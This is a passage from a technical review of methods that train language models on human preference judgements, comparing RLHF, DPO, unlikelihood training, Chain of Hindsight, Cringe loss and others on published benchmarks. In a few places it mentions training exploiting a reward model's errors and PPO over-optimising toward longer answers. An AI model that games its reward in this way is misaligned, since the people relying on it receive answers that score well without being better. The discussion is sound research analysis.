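All three versions increased the reward, but this doesn't show that a model can learn from rejected answers alone, because the penalty term brings accepted answers into reject-only training. Apart from a constant, −KL(p₀, p) is the average of log p over the reference model's answers, half of which are accepted. With β = 2, the penalty adds a weight of 1 to accepted answers and 1 to rejected ones, cancelling the weight of −1 that rejected answers already have. On average, reject-only training at this setting is therefore the same as accept-only training if the reference model wrote the answers.

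In the combined version, the same calculation gives accepted answers a weight of 0.75 and rejected ones a weight of −0.25. Of the three versions, only this one trains the model to make rejected answers less likely. It was the fastest to raise the reward and also the fastest to exploit the reward model's errors. Its win rate against the original Gemma model, as judged by GPT-4, was good at first but fell partway through training. An automatic maths check is much harder to exploit, so maths experiments can fail to show this drawback of faster learning.

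### Why lowering probabilities can ruin a model

SFT pushes a token's score up less and less as the token's probability approaches one. When training lowers a token's probability, the push approaches full strength as the probability nears zero. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, training can go on forever making a negligible answer even less likely.

The probability that a rejected answer loses must go to other answers. Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training repeatedly lowers C. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. After three steps they are 0.89, 0.11 and 0.001. B has lost most of its probability even though nobody rejected it, because each step raises the scores of the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and A was more likely than B. Tajwar and colleagues show that this is why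 negative gradients are mode-seeking even on fixed data. If A is a good continuation, the model improves quickly. If A is likely only because the model has just used that word, the output may become repetitive.

A rejected answer also contains many ordinary words. Training the model to make the whole answer less likely makes those words less likely too, and the shared parameters spread the change to other prompts. If nothing raises the probability of those words again, the model can lose its ability to write normal text.

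With fresh samples, the average pressure against a rejected answer shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely, because the model writes it less often. A stored answer is pushed down at full strength on every pass through the data, however rarely the model would now write it. Negative gradients are therefore easier to control when the samples are fresh, which may help to explain why the two work well together.

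Researchers have used other methods to keep training stable. Tajwar and colleagues found that their penalised version of best-of-n quickly became unstable, so they stopped lowering an answer's probability once it fell below a threshold. Abdolmaleki and colleagues needed a β above 1 to keep reject-only training stable. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to each training signal, which counters the same problem.

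In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the log probability in the loss for correct answers but use the plain probability, p, for incorrect ones. This caps the penalty, and its gradient, p ∇ log p, fades as p approaches zero, much as it does with fresh samples. They trained three small models on eight self-generated answers per maths problem, weighting correct answers 1 and incorrect ones −0.2. Trained on the MATH dataset, the models averaged 37.0%, 48.7% and 44.3% on seven maths benchmarks, against 25.6%, 45.8% and 42.4% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

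The rejected answers may not account for all of these gains. The researchers used a learning rate five times higher for rejection-sampling fine-tuning than for their own method, and ran the two in different software. Their formula also penalizes the probability of the whole answer, which would have almost no effect, because a 200-token answer with an average token probability of 0.9 has a total probability of less than one in a billion. The software may apply the penalty differently, such as token by token. Changing the weight on incorrect answers from −0.2 to −0.8 moved average accuracy only between 36.8% and 37.5%. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but it would also fit a penalty that has little effect.

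They ran one smaller test on general preferences, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. Its average score on three standard benchmarks was 33.2%, against 31.4% with DPO and 28.0% before training. They suggest the gain was smaller than in maths because preference labels are noisier. The test did not include fine-tuning on preferred answers alone, so it does not measure what the rejected answers added.

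## Supervised methods that learn from rejected answers

RLHF learns from rejected answers, but it needs a reward model and a steady supply of fresh samples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred answers needs neither, but it doesn't use the rejected ones. Several methods train on a fixed set of judged answers, as SFT does, but also learn from the rejected answers.

### Unlikelihood training

The most direct approach is to add a term to the SFT loss that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. As Liu and colleagues write it in *Chain of Hindsight*, with γ for the weight of the new term, the loss for one pair is

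L = −log p(w | x) + γ log p(l | x)

This is called unlikelihood training. In this form, it is as unstable as any other method that pushes down the probability of stored answers without limit. An older form instead adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for each rejected token, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the gradient shrinks as p approaches zero.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, point to another problem, which is that the loss does not control which tokens gain the probability that the rejected token loses. If a rejected token has a probability of 0.9, removing it makes the other tokens together ten times as likely, including those that make no sense in that position.

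Liu and colleagues tried unlikelihood training on GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters. It made the model slightly worse at summarising and at recognising which of two dialogues people preferred. Plain SFT on the preferred answers improved both.

### Tagging answers as good or bad

Conditional SFT avoids negative gradients by training on both answers with a tag in front of each. The model learns to produce the preferred answer after a tag such as "good" and the rejected answer after a tag such as "bad". When responding to users, it generates answers after the "good" tag. Every update raises the probability of some text, so training is as stable as ordinary SFT. AlpacaFarm includes a version of this method called reward conditioning.

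With unlimited data and an exact fit, however, the rejected answers would make no difference to users. Given the good tag, the model would assign each answer the same probability as a model fine-tuned for one round on preferred answers. In the four-answer example, A, B, C and D would have probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01 after the bad tag, but that tag isn't used when the model answers users.

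Any advantage must therefore come from how the model learns from limited data. Training on both answers can teach the model what they have in common, and the good tag may then capture what makes the preferred one better. But using the tag barely lowers the loss. For a pair of answers, knowing the tag saves at most one bit when predicting an answer. If the loss on a 200-token answer is 400 bits, that is a saving of 0.25%.

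### Hindsight relabelling

Conditional SFT resembles hindsight relabelling, a technique from reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent is told to fetch a blue ball but fetches a red one. Changing the instruction to "fetch a red ball" turns the failed attempt into a useful example of success.

*HIGhER* (Cideron and Seurin, 2019) applied this to agents that follow written instructions in BabyAI, a simulated environment. The system used successful attempts to learn how to describe what an agent had achieved. When an agent failed, the system wrote a new instruction that matched the outcome and marked the attempt as a success.

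Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. They treated a wrong answer to a reasoning problem as a correct response to an instruction to give a wrong answer. They tested the method on 12 BigBench reasoning tasks and report results that match or exceed SFT.

The case for relabelling is weaker for language models than for the agent with the ball. Someone may want a red ball, so the relabelled attempt teaches the agent a useful skill. Being able to write wrong answers on request is of little use to a language model, unless learning the difference between right and wrong answers also improves its right ones.

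### How Chain of Hindsight works

Chain of Hindsight, Liu and colleagues' alternative to SFT and RLHF, puts the preferred and rejected answers into the same training text. For a question about explaining neural networks to a child, the text would contain the question, then "a bad answer is" followed by the rejected answer, then "a good answer is" followed by the preferred one. The model then learns to predict the preferred answer with the rejected one in its context.

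Software builds these texts from existing judgements, so people don't have to write any feedback. It picks a template at random from a list and fills in the answers. Some templates put the good answer first, and others use comparisons such as "worse" and "better". The February 2023 version of the paper also allows longer chains of several answers sorted from worst to best.

The loss excludes the feedback text, because training the model to predict it would make the model generate feedback when users want answers. The paper's February version applied loss only to the best answer and used the others as context. The formula in the final version, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, applies loss to every answer, though the text still describes averaging it over the last one. If every answer carries loss, training also teaches the model to write bad answers after a bad label, as in conditional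 SFT.

Preferred and rejected answers often share most of their words, so a model could predict much of the good answer by copying the bad one, without learning what separates them. The researchers therefore hide a random share of the earlier tokens during training, 15% in the February version and between 0% and 5% in the final one. They also mix in ordinary pretraining text so that the model doesn't overfit to the judged answers.

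At inference, the Chain of Hindsight prompt contains only the question and a positive phrase such as "Good", with no bad answer to improve on. The training texts most like this prompt are those with the good answer first, and for that answer the training is the same as conditional SFT. With unlimited data, this prompt would again give the distribution of preferred answers, so any advantage over training on preferred answers alone must also come from learning more from limited data.

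The February version reports how changes to the method affected a GPT-J model. ROUGE measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary.

| Training | Average ROUGE on summaries | Preferred dialogue identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.23 | 43.8 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 24.87 | 62.3 |
| SFT on preferred and rejected answers, without tags | 20.35 | 49.8 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 19.97 | 41.5 |
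| Chain of Hindsight | 26.90 | 78.8 |
| Chain of Hindsight without masking | 25.35 | 75.2 |
| Chain of Hindsight with one kind of feedback phrase | 24.78 | 60.6 |
| Chain of Hindsight with good and bad labels swapped | 11.27 | 18.9 |

Swapping the labels made the model choose the wrong dialogue 81% of the time, which confirms that it uses them. More surprisingly, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT on preferred answers when it used a single feedback phrase, even though it still had access to the rejected answers. Its advantage appeared only with more varied phrases. Seeing both answers was evidently not enough, and a fixed phrase may be too easy for the model to ignore.

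### The evidence for Chain of Hindsight

For the final version, Liu and colleagues hired 75 people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers judged accuracy, coherence and coverage separately, and the table shows the average of the three.

| Compared with | Preferred Chain of Hindsight (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred the other method (%) | Chain of Hindsight's share without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
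| Pretrained model | 57.5 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 74 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 44.0 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 61 |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 59 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 17.0 | 21.4 | 74 |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 60 |

Chain of Hindsight won every comparison, and its win over conditional SFT suggests that showing the model the answers together helps more than tags alone. But it beat SFT and RLHF by almost the same margin. If we leave out ties, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that RLHF would beat SFT only about 51% of the time. Either RLHF gained almost nothing from its reward model on this task, or the PPO baseline was weak.

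Another human study, also using GPT-J and Reddit summaries, gives a rough check on Liu and colleagues' PPO baseline. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that people preferred an SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, which leaves up to 57% for PPO. That is a larger lead than 51%, but this comparison had only 122 respondents, so the margin of error is about 9 points if each gave one verdict. The SFT model had also learned from human-written summaries, not from preferred answers. The result therefore raises some doubt about the baseline but doesn't settle the matter.

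The February and final versions also describe the tuning of PPO differently. The February version used the same training settings for Chain of Hindsight and all the baselines, which is a poor way to get the best from PPO. The final version says that PPO and the reward model were tuned for the best possible results.

The automatic test on dialogue measures how well a model can identify which of two existing dialogues people preferred. A model can do this well without being able to write good answers itself. The test also suits Chain of Hindsight, whose training texts place good and bad answers side by side with labels. RLHF stores much of its knowledge about preferences in the reward model, which this test does not use.

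People also judged generated dialogues, but without talking to the models. The researchers took existing conversations, kept the human turns and replaced the assistant's turns with new ones, so a human reply could refer to something the model hadn't written. In the February version, labellers preferred Chain of Hindsight to SFT by 27.6% to 16.1%, with more than half of the comparisons tied. They preferred it to RLHF by 34.6% to 21.4%.

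The February version of the Chain of Hindsight paper reports 15 labellers and the final version 75, yet the dialogue results against the pretrained model are identical. In both versions, people preferred Chain of Hindsight by 49.5% to 15.2%, with 35.3% ties. Both versions also give the same accuracy ratings for summaries, which favour Chain of Hindsight over RLHF by 38.7% to 31.8%, with 29.5% ties.

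Liu and colleagues also found that Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT in small models and better only in larger ones. This fits their account that the method relies on the model's existing ability to understand comparisons written in words.

In another test, models wrote a summary and were then asked to improve it twice. RLHF's first summaries scored only slightly below Chain of Hindsight's, but only Chain of Hindsight improved its summaries on the later requests. Chain of Hindsight's training texts closely resemble requests for a better version, so this result is evidence of a useful extra skill more than of better first answers.

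### Direct preference optimisation

DPO takes a different route, using the mathematics of RLHF to remove the reinforcement learning. Its starting point is q, the best possible model under RLHF's KL penalty. The formula for q gives the best model for any reward, and Rafailov and colleagues turn it around to give the reward for which a model is best:

r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β log Z

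Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for w and l, so it drops out of the gap between their scores, which is all that the Bradley–Terry formula uses. The last step is to replace q with p, the model in training:

g = β log(p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)) − β log(p(l | x) / p₀(l | x))

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

L = −log P

This is the reward model's loss, with β log(p / p₀) as the score. An answer scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. Fitting the scores to the judgements changes the language model itself, so the method needs neither a separate reward model nor answers generated during training.

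The gradient also resembles that of a reward model:

∇L = −β (1 − P) (∇ log p(w | x) − ∇ log p(l | x))

Each step raises the probability of w and lowers that of l. The weight 1 − P is one half at the start, when p equals p₀, and shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly. Plain unlikelihood training has no such weight, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without it.

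A small β only weakly limits how far training changes the probabilities of w and l. At β = 0.1, one of the settings tested, P reaches 95% only when the ratio between the two probabilities has grown by a factor of about 6 trillion. In long answers, small changes to each token can produce that growth. If both answers have 200 tokens, it is enough for each token of w to become about 8% more probable and each token of l about 7% less probable.

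DPO can make both the preferred answer w and the rejected answer l less likely, as Tajwar and colleagues observed, because its loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Halving the probability of w and cutting that of l to a tenth reduces the loss exactly as much as making w five times as probable and leaving l unchanged.

Having only one judgement per pair causes a further problem. The derivation assumes that judges choose w with some probability between zero and one, which could be estimated from many judgements of the same pair. Most datasets contain only one, so w appears to win every time. Increasing the ratio then always lowers the loss, and the model may move much further from the reference model than the chosen β would suggest. To limit this, developers have to rely on stopping training early, or on similar pairs that push the model in different directions.

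DPO also depends on a fixed set of answers. Ideally, these come from the reference model, but public datasets often contain answers from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference model, which makes the judged answers more like its own. Standard DPO still never tests what the trained model writes, so if the model develops a new fault, the data may contain no example of it.

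The DPO experiments suggest that the benefit of avoiding reinforcement learning can outweigh these losses. In one, GPT-2 was trained to write positive film reviews, with an automatic sentiment classifier choosing the preferred answers. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's true scores. In that case, PPO's shortfall came from optimisation, because the reward it used was accurate. In a comparison with 272 respondents, people preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to PPO's 58% of the time.

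### Pairwise Cringe loss

The Cringe loss controls where the probability goes when training lowers a rejected token. For each token in a rejected answer, software samples an alternative from the five other tokens that the model considers most likely. Write s for the rejected token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and s* for the alternative's. The loss for that token is

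C = −log(e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + e^s))

This pushes the rejected token down and the alternative up by equal amounts, and the push fades once the alternative is far more likely than the rejected token. In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C is the rejected token. If the software samples A as the alternative, the push on C has a strength of 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. When C has fallen to 0.001 and A has risen to 0.89, the strength is only about 0.001, while a plain penalty on log p would still push at almost full strength.

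The alternative token is the model's own guess, so it may be no better than the token it replaces. The method works if the model's likely tokens are usually sensible.

Xu and colleagues, at Meta, adapted this loss to pairwise choices. They add the SFT loss on w to a small multiple of the Cringe loss on l, then multiply the sum by a gate:

1 / (1 + e^((M − b)/τ))

M is log p(w | x) − log p(l | x), the lead that the model already gives the preferred answer. The setting b determines how large a lead is enough, and τ determines how gradually the gate closes, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence. The method uses no reference model and no KL penalty.

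The method was tested on AlpacaFarm's 10,000 human choices, starting from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model as the other methods. An automatic judge compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003.

| Method | Reward model used | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations, the starting model | No | 36.7 |
| Cringe loss with every winner "good" and every loser "bad" | No | 45.9 |
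| PPO | Yes | 48.5 |
| DPO | No | 50.2 |
| Pairwise Cringe, first round | No | 52.0 |
| DPO, second round | Yes | 53.6 |
| Pairwise Cringe, second round | Yes | 54.7 |

In the first round, DPO and Pairwise Cringe both scored higher without a reward model than PPO did with one, so supervised training can use rejected answers well. The result also supports treating judgements as comparisons, since the version that labelled every losing answer as bad scored six points lower. Such labels discard the fact that an answer may have narrowly lost to an excellent one.

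The headline figure of 54.7% comes from the second round, which, unlike the first, uses a reward model. The first-round model generated four answers to each of AlpacaFarm's 20,000 unjudged prompts, and the benchmark's reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. DPO gained slightly more from a second round than Pairwise Cringe did. Much of the benefit therefore comes from fresh samples, whichever loss developers use.

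The small differences between win rates are uncertain. With 805 test prompts, sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of up to 1.8 points, about the size of Pairwise Cringe's lead over DPO in the first round. Changing b from −10 to 0 lowered the first-round result from 52.0% to 50.9%. Xu and colleagues also evaluated an existing PPO model without retuning it, which may have put PPO at a disadvantage.

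### Learning from written critiques

Unlikelihood training, conditional SFT, DPO and the Cringe loss are all attempts to learn more from a judgement that contains at most one bit. Another option is to ask people for critiques, which explain what is wrong with an answer and how to fix it. A 30-token critique with two bits of information per token contains 60 bits, though some of them will only reflect how the critique is worded.

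*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) describes imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), a method that turns critiques into training data. A model writes an answer, and a person criticises it. A second model, called the refiner, uses the answer and the critique to write several improved versions. Software selects a good one, and the original model learns it by SFT. The flawed answer is never a training target, but the new target corrects its particular fault.

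The first experiments with ILF used short Python programs, which unit tests could check automatically. The refiner learned from 44 critiques with human-written corrections. It then used 78 more critiques to produce 78 corrected programs that passed the tests, and a 6.1-billion-parameter model was then fine-tuned on those programs. This model solved 36% of new problems in one attempt, compared with 26% without fine-tuning and 22% after SFT on the dataset's own solutions. The paper's headline improvement from 22% to 36% therefore overstates the gain over the original model, which was 10 percentage points.

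SFT on human-written corrections reached 33%, so most of the benefit came from corrected versions of the model's own programs. Chen and colleagues suggest that these are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model already writes. Many of the dataset's solutions, though correct, were improbable under the model.

The critiques were few, but each sample, consisting of a critique and a correction, took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. At AlpacaFarm's implied price of about 30 cents per judgement, the same money would buy more than 75 pairwise choices. That ratio is only a rough guide, because programming needs more skill than comparing chat answers. Still, improvement per judgement can be a misleading measure when one judgement takes half an hour and another takes seconds.

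Their experiment on Reddit summaries compares the two kinds of judgement more directly. For each of 5,000 posts, the same person chose between two summaries and wrote a critique of a third. A FeedME model used each critique to write five improved summaries, then scored them itself. The summary it scored highest beat a random one of the five 56% of the time, while the longest summary did so 65% of the time.

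Summaries from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on different targets were then compared with human-written summaries. The model trained on improved summaries won 31.3% of comparisons, versus 28.9% for the model trained on human-written summaries and 27.3% for the model trained on the original summaries, which had not been critiqued. Using the critiques to improve the summaries before SFT thus raised the win rate by about four points over SFT on the originals.

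The pairwise choices were more useful than the critiques when a reward model learned from them. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the FeedME model beat every model that relied on fine-tuning alone, including the one trained with critiques. However, this method had to generate 64 summaries for every reply, whereas the fine-tuned models wrote one. A critique contains more information than a pairwise choice, but SFT on a single corrected summary apparently used only part of it, while the reward model could apply what it learned from one-bit choices to many new candidates.

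Combining the two worked best. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the model trained with critiques, its choices matched human-written summaries, with a win rate of 50.8%. That figure comes from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries, so the gap between it and 31.3% only roughly measures what the reward model added.

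## Comparisons with the same number of human judgements

To test which method makes better use of human judgements, researchers have to give both methods the same judgements and start from the same model. They should also put similar effort into tuning each method and have the same people or the same automatic judge evaluate the results.

Prompts are harder to equalise, because the right choice depends on what is being tested. A test of label efficiency should let RLHF use extra prompts that require no human judgements, but a test of the training algorithms alone should use the same prompts for both methods.

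### AlpacaFarm's results

AlpacaFarm meets most of these conditions. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations and used the resulting model as the starting point for every method. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of this model's answers and chose the one they preferred in each pair. After training, crowdworkers compared each new model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of text-davinci-003. The preference choices cost about $3,000, and each evaluation cost $242.

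The researchers also ran the whole process in simulation, using other language models to label the training data and evaluate the results. They tested three of the methods only in simulation.

| Method | Win rate, human labels and judges (%) | Win rate, simulated labels and judges (%) | Average answer length, human labels (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1 | 46.8 | 496 to 683, depending on training time |
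| DPO | – | 46.8 | – |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7 | 45.0 | – |
| Expert iteration | 45.7 | 41.9 | 458 |
| Starting model | 44.3 | 36.7 | 278 |
| Binary FeedME | 37.9 | 36.6 | 371 |
| Quark | – | 35.6 | – |
| Binary reward conditioning | – | 32.4 | – |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the human results imply that PPO's answers would beat Binary FeedME's about 67% of the time and the starting model's about 61%.

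### Where PPO's lead comes from

PPO scored 17.2 points more than Binary FeedME. Expert iteration helps to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training method, because it uses a reward model, as PPO does, but trains by SFT, as Binary FeedME does. It scored 7.8 points more than Binary FeedME and 9.4 points less than PPO.

Three changes contribute to the 7.8 points. Expert iteration trained on answers picked by a reward model instead of by people, used the best of 16 answers instead of the better of two, and used 20,000 new instructions instead of the 10,000 that people had judged. People could also have picked the best of 16, but that takes 15 pairwise choices per instruction. For 20,000 instructions, those 300,000 choices would cost about $90,000 at AlpacaFarm's prices. The reward model needed only the 10,000 human choices it was already trained on, though its picks were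 less accurate than people's would have been.

Most of the 7.8 points, however, reflect Binary FeedME's poor result. Expert iteration beat the starting model by only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error, while Binary FeedME fell 6.4 points below it. The reward model picked better answers than expert iteration's score suggests. Giving users the answer it ranked best of 16, without training the language model further, won 51% of comparisons. SFT on answers picked in the same way kept only about a fifth of the gain over the starting model.

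PPO performed better than expert iteration with the same reward model and the same new instructions, and it needed fewer samples. Its performance peaked after 20,000 to 41,000 answers (40 to 80 steps of 512 answers each). Expert iteration generated 320,000 answers to find its training targets and took more than four hours on a machine with eight processors, while PPO reached its peak in under two hours.

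The simulated results split the gap more evenly, with 5.3 points between Binary FeedME and expert iteration and 4.9 between expert iteration and PPO.

Neither access to rejected answers nor a reward model was enough to produce an improvement. Binary reward conditioning, AlpacaFarm's version of conditional SFT, trained on both answers in every pair but scored 4.3 points below the starting model in simulation. Quark scores the language model's own answers with a reward model, trains on the highest-scoring group and repeats the process with fresh answers. The rewards rose during training, but the final model did no better than the starting model.

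In Dubois and colleagues' simulation, DPO matched PPO without a separate reward model or any of the 20,000 extra instructions. This counts against their suggestion that learning a reward model may be important, which they based on the failures of Binary FeedME and binary reward conditioning. DPO used the same pairs as Binary FeedME and scored 10.2 points higher, so the rejected answers were valuable to a method that could use them. Xu and colleagues provide similar evidence, with DPO slightly outscoring PPO on AlpacaFarm's human choices.

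### Why Binary FeedME fell short of the ideal

In the ideal calculation, a model that exactly imitates the winners of pairs beats the original in up to two thirds of comparisons. Noisy judges reduce this. AlpacaFarm's agreement rate implies that each label is right about 74% of the time, if errors are independent. A perfect imitator of the picks would then give the better answer in

0.74 × 2/3 + 0.26 × 1/3 ≈ 58%

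of comparisons with the original. Equally noisy evaluators would record this as

0.74 × 0.58 + 0.26 × 0.42 ≈ 54%

A model that beats the starting model 54% of the time should win about 48% of the time against text-davinci-003, compared with the starting model's 44.3%. Even perfect imitation of the preferred answers would therefore have gained only about four points, which would have been barely detectable in this evaluation. Binary FeedME won about ten points less often than the expected 48%.

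A likely reason is that 10,000 answers were too few for the random details to cancel out. The targets also came from sampling at a temperature of 1.0, while the finished models answered at 0.7, which makes unlikely words rarer. The targets therefore contained more odd word choices than the starting model's answers did in the evaluation, and the model may have learned some of them during SFT.

Tuning may also have played a part. The paper's appendix gives detailed settings for PPO, Quark and DPO, but none for Binary FeedME.

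The evidence that Binary FeedME failed to improve the model is stronger than the evidence that it made the model worse. In simulation, it changed the win rate by only 0.1 points. The starting model's human score may also have been too high by chance. Crowdworkers rated that model 3.6 points above one fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations, but Dubois and colleagues did not expect this to reflect a real difference in quality. If the starting score was too high, Binary FeedME harmed the model less than measured and PPO improved it more, but the gap between the two methods would be the same.

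### Other explanations for the gap

Longer answers probably account for part of PPO's lead. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and answers containing lists 69% of the time. Among the reward-model methods that people evaluated, those with longer answers had higher win rates.

The crowdworkers gave PPO a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they averaged 333. On AlpacaEval, a related benchmark with an automatic judge, ChatGPT had no such limit and won 89% of comparisons, while the PPO model won 44%. A win rate in AlpacaFarm is therefore a poor measure of how capable a model is overall. But length can't explain the whole ranking, since Binary FeedME wrote longer answers than the starting model and lost more often.

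The 20,000 extra instructions make the result harder to explain. Running expert iteration on only the 10,000 judged instructions, with the reward model picking from the same pairs as the crowdworkers, would show how much of the 7.8 points came from new prompts and stronger selection.

The researchers had people evaluate the PPO model at several stages of training, and its win rate rose and then fell as over-optimisation set in. If they reported the highest of these noisy measurements, PPO's figure is probably a little too high, but the error would have to be very large to account for all of its 17-point lead.

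It is less clear how far the result generalises. The test used one model with 7 billion parameters, simple requests with no follow-up questions, and at most 16 crowdworkers. Chain of Hindsight's human evaluation of summaries implied that RLHF would beat SFT on preferred answers only about 51% of the time, though the paper's PPO baseline may have been weak.

### Preferred-FT and SLiC-HF

Two other papers from 2023 include SFT on answers that people picked. Both use human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, which OpenAI had collected for an earlier project. The summaries came from other models, so SFT on the chosen ones could also transfer some of those models' abilities.

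Rafailov and colleagues trained the same GPT-J model with Preferred-FT, PPO and DPO, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at its best temperature. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the SFT model it started from. Raising the temperature hurt PPO much more than DPO, and at high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the untuned GPT-J.

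The dialogue test in the direct preference optimization (DPO) paper started from Pythia 2.8B and used Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 judged conversations. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers (Preferred-FT), then ran DPO on the same judgements. The DPO model's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers, but those of the model trained only with Preferred-FT did not. The judgements evidently still contained useful information after Preferred-FT.

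That test had no working version of PPO. The researchers tried a public PPO model trained on the same dataset but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat untuned Pythia. As a stand-in for PPO, they used the best of 128 answers from the Preferred-FT model, and DPO did about as well as this stand-in or better.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, provide a closer test of what the rejected answers add. They worked at Google with 64,000 human choices and a 770-million-parameter T5 model. Their method, sequence likelihood calibration, uses the loss

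L = max(0, δ − log p(w | x) + log p(l | x)) − λ log p(t | x)

The first part raises the probability of the preferred answer w relative to the rejected answer l until the gap between their log probabilities reaches δ. Here δ is 1, so the first part stops having an effect once w is about 2.7 times as probable as l. The second part is ordinary SFT on a target t, such as a human-written summary, and keeps the model from changing too much. The weight λ sets the strength of this second part.

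They also trained an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on the human choices to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The model served as the automatic judge and, in some runs, also picked or labelled the training answers.

| Training after SFT | Win rate against human-written summaries (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.6 |
| SFT on summaries that people preferred | 51.7 | 31.2 |
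| SFT on the best of 8 new summaries, picked by the ranking model | 65.4 | 28.3 |
| SLiC on the human pairs | 82.9 | 41.0 |
| SLiC on new summaries, labelled by the ranking model | 86.2 | 38.0 |

SFT on the summaries people preferred gained 6.7 points. SLiC, trained on the same human comparisons, gained 38 points without using the ranking model to create training data. Neither run had extra judgements or new samples, so the difference comes from how SLiC used the rejected summaries.

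The size of that difference is much less reliable than its direction. The ranking model had learned from the same human choices, so it would share any bias in them, and SLiC's summaries were much longer. When SLiC was trained directly on the human pairs, its summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose the best checkpoint from that run, which also favours SLiC when the same model judges the result.

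Human raters confirmed part of the ranking. They compared four summaries for each of 100 posts and chose the one from SLiC on new summaries as the best 73% of the time, the human-written summary 13%, and the summaries from the starting model and from SFT on the ranking model's picks 5% each. They didn't evaluate SFT on human picks, which had a 51.7% win rate in the table.

The researchers compared SLiC's summaries with those from OpenAI's earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model rather than training their own PPO model. People preferred SLiC's summaries 66% of the time when a ranking model had labelled its training pairs. When a reward model that scored one summary at a time had labelled them, people preferred SLiC's summaries 56% of the time, a lead that was not statistically significant. SLiC's summaries were slightly longer, and the two methods did about equally well on summaries of similar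 length.

### When a reward model does the picking

Two further studies test SFT on answers that a reward model picked. They help separate the benefit of selecting better answers from the benefit of using rejected ones, but they can't show how well people's own picks would have worked.

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues at Amazon (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 9,000 conversations and then compared several methods. Their own method generates 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. It keeps every pair in which the reward model gives one answer a high enough probability of beating the other, such as 85%, and trains on those pairs with DPO. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare the finished models with text-davinci-003 on 300 questions.

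The prompts came from a sample of about 10,300 human comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and from WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to factual questions. The researchers used a public reward model trained on several large datasets. For WebGPT, they also used a second reward model trained only on WebGPT.

| Method | HH-RLHF, public reward model (% won) | WebGPT, public reward model (% won) | WebGPT, reward model trained on WebGPT alone (% won) |
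|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| DPO on the original human pairs (no reward model) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| SFT on the best of 16 answers | 60.2 | 71.0 | 68.2 |
| PPO | 69.2 | 69.8 | 65.2 |
| RS-DPO with an 85% threshold | 74.2 | 74.9 | 72.3 |

Only the last column comes close to using equal human judgements, because the public reward model was trained on far more comparisons than DPO received. In that column, PPO scored three points lower than SFT on answers selected by the reward model. The standard error of each win rate is about 2.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But PPO shows no sign of the 9.4-point lead it had over expert iteration in AlpacaFarm.

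PPO had some disadvantages in this comparison. It trained on at most 12,800 answers (200 steps of 64), while SFT chose its targets from about 195,000. The researchers also stored the language model and the reward model at reduced precision to fit PPO into memory.

Khaki and colleagues also used DPO to train on the best and worst of the 16 answers, which shows how much the worst answer adds to SFT on the best one. The win rate rose from 60.2% to 72.5% with HH-RLHF prompts, but only from 68.2% to 69.2% with WebGPT and its own reward model. How much a rejected answer helps can therefore depend on the data, even with the same starting model and training method.

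Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, looked at which answers a model should learn from. Their method accepts a sampled answer with probability

e^((r − r_max)/β)

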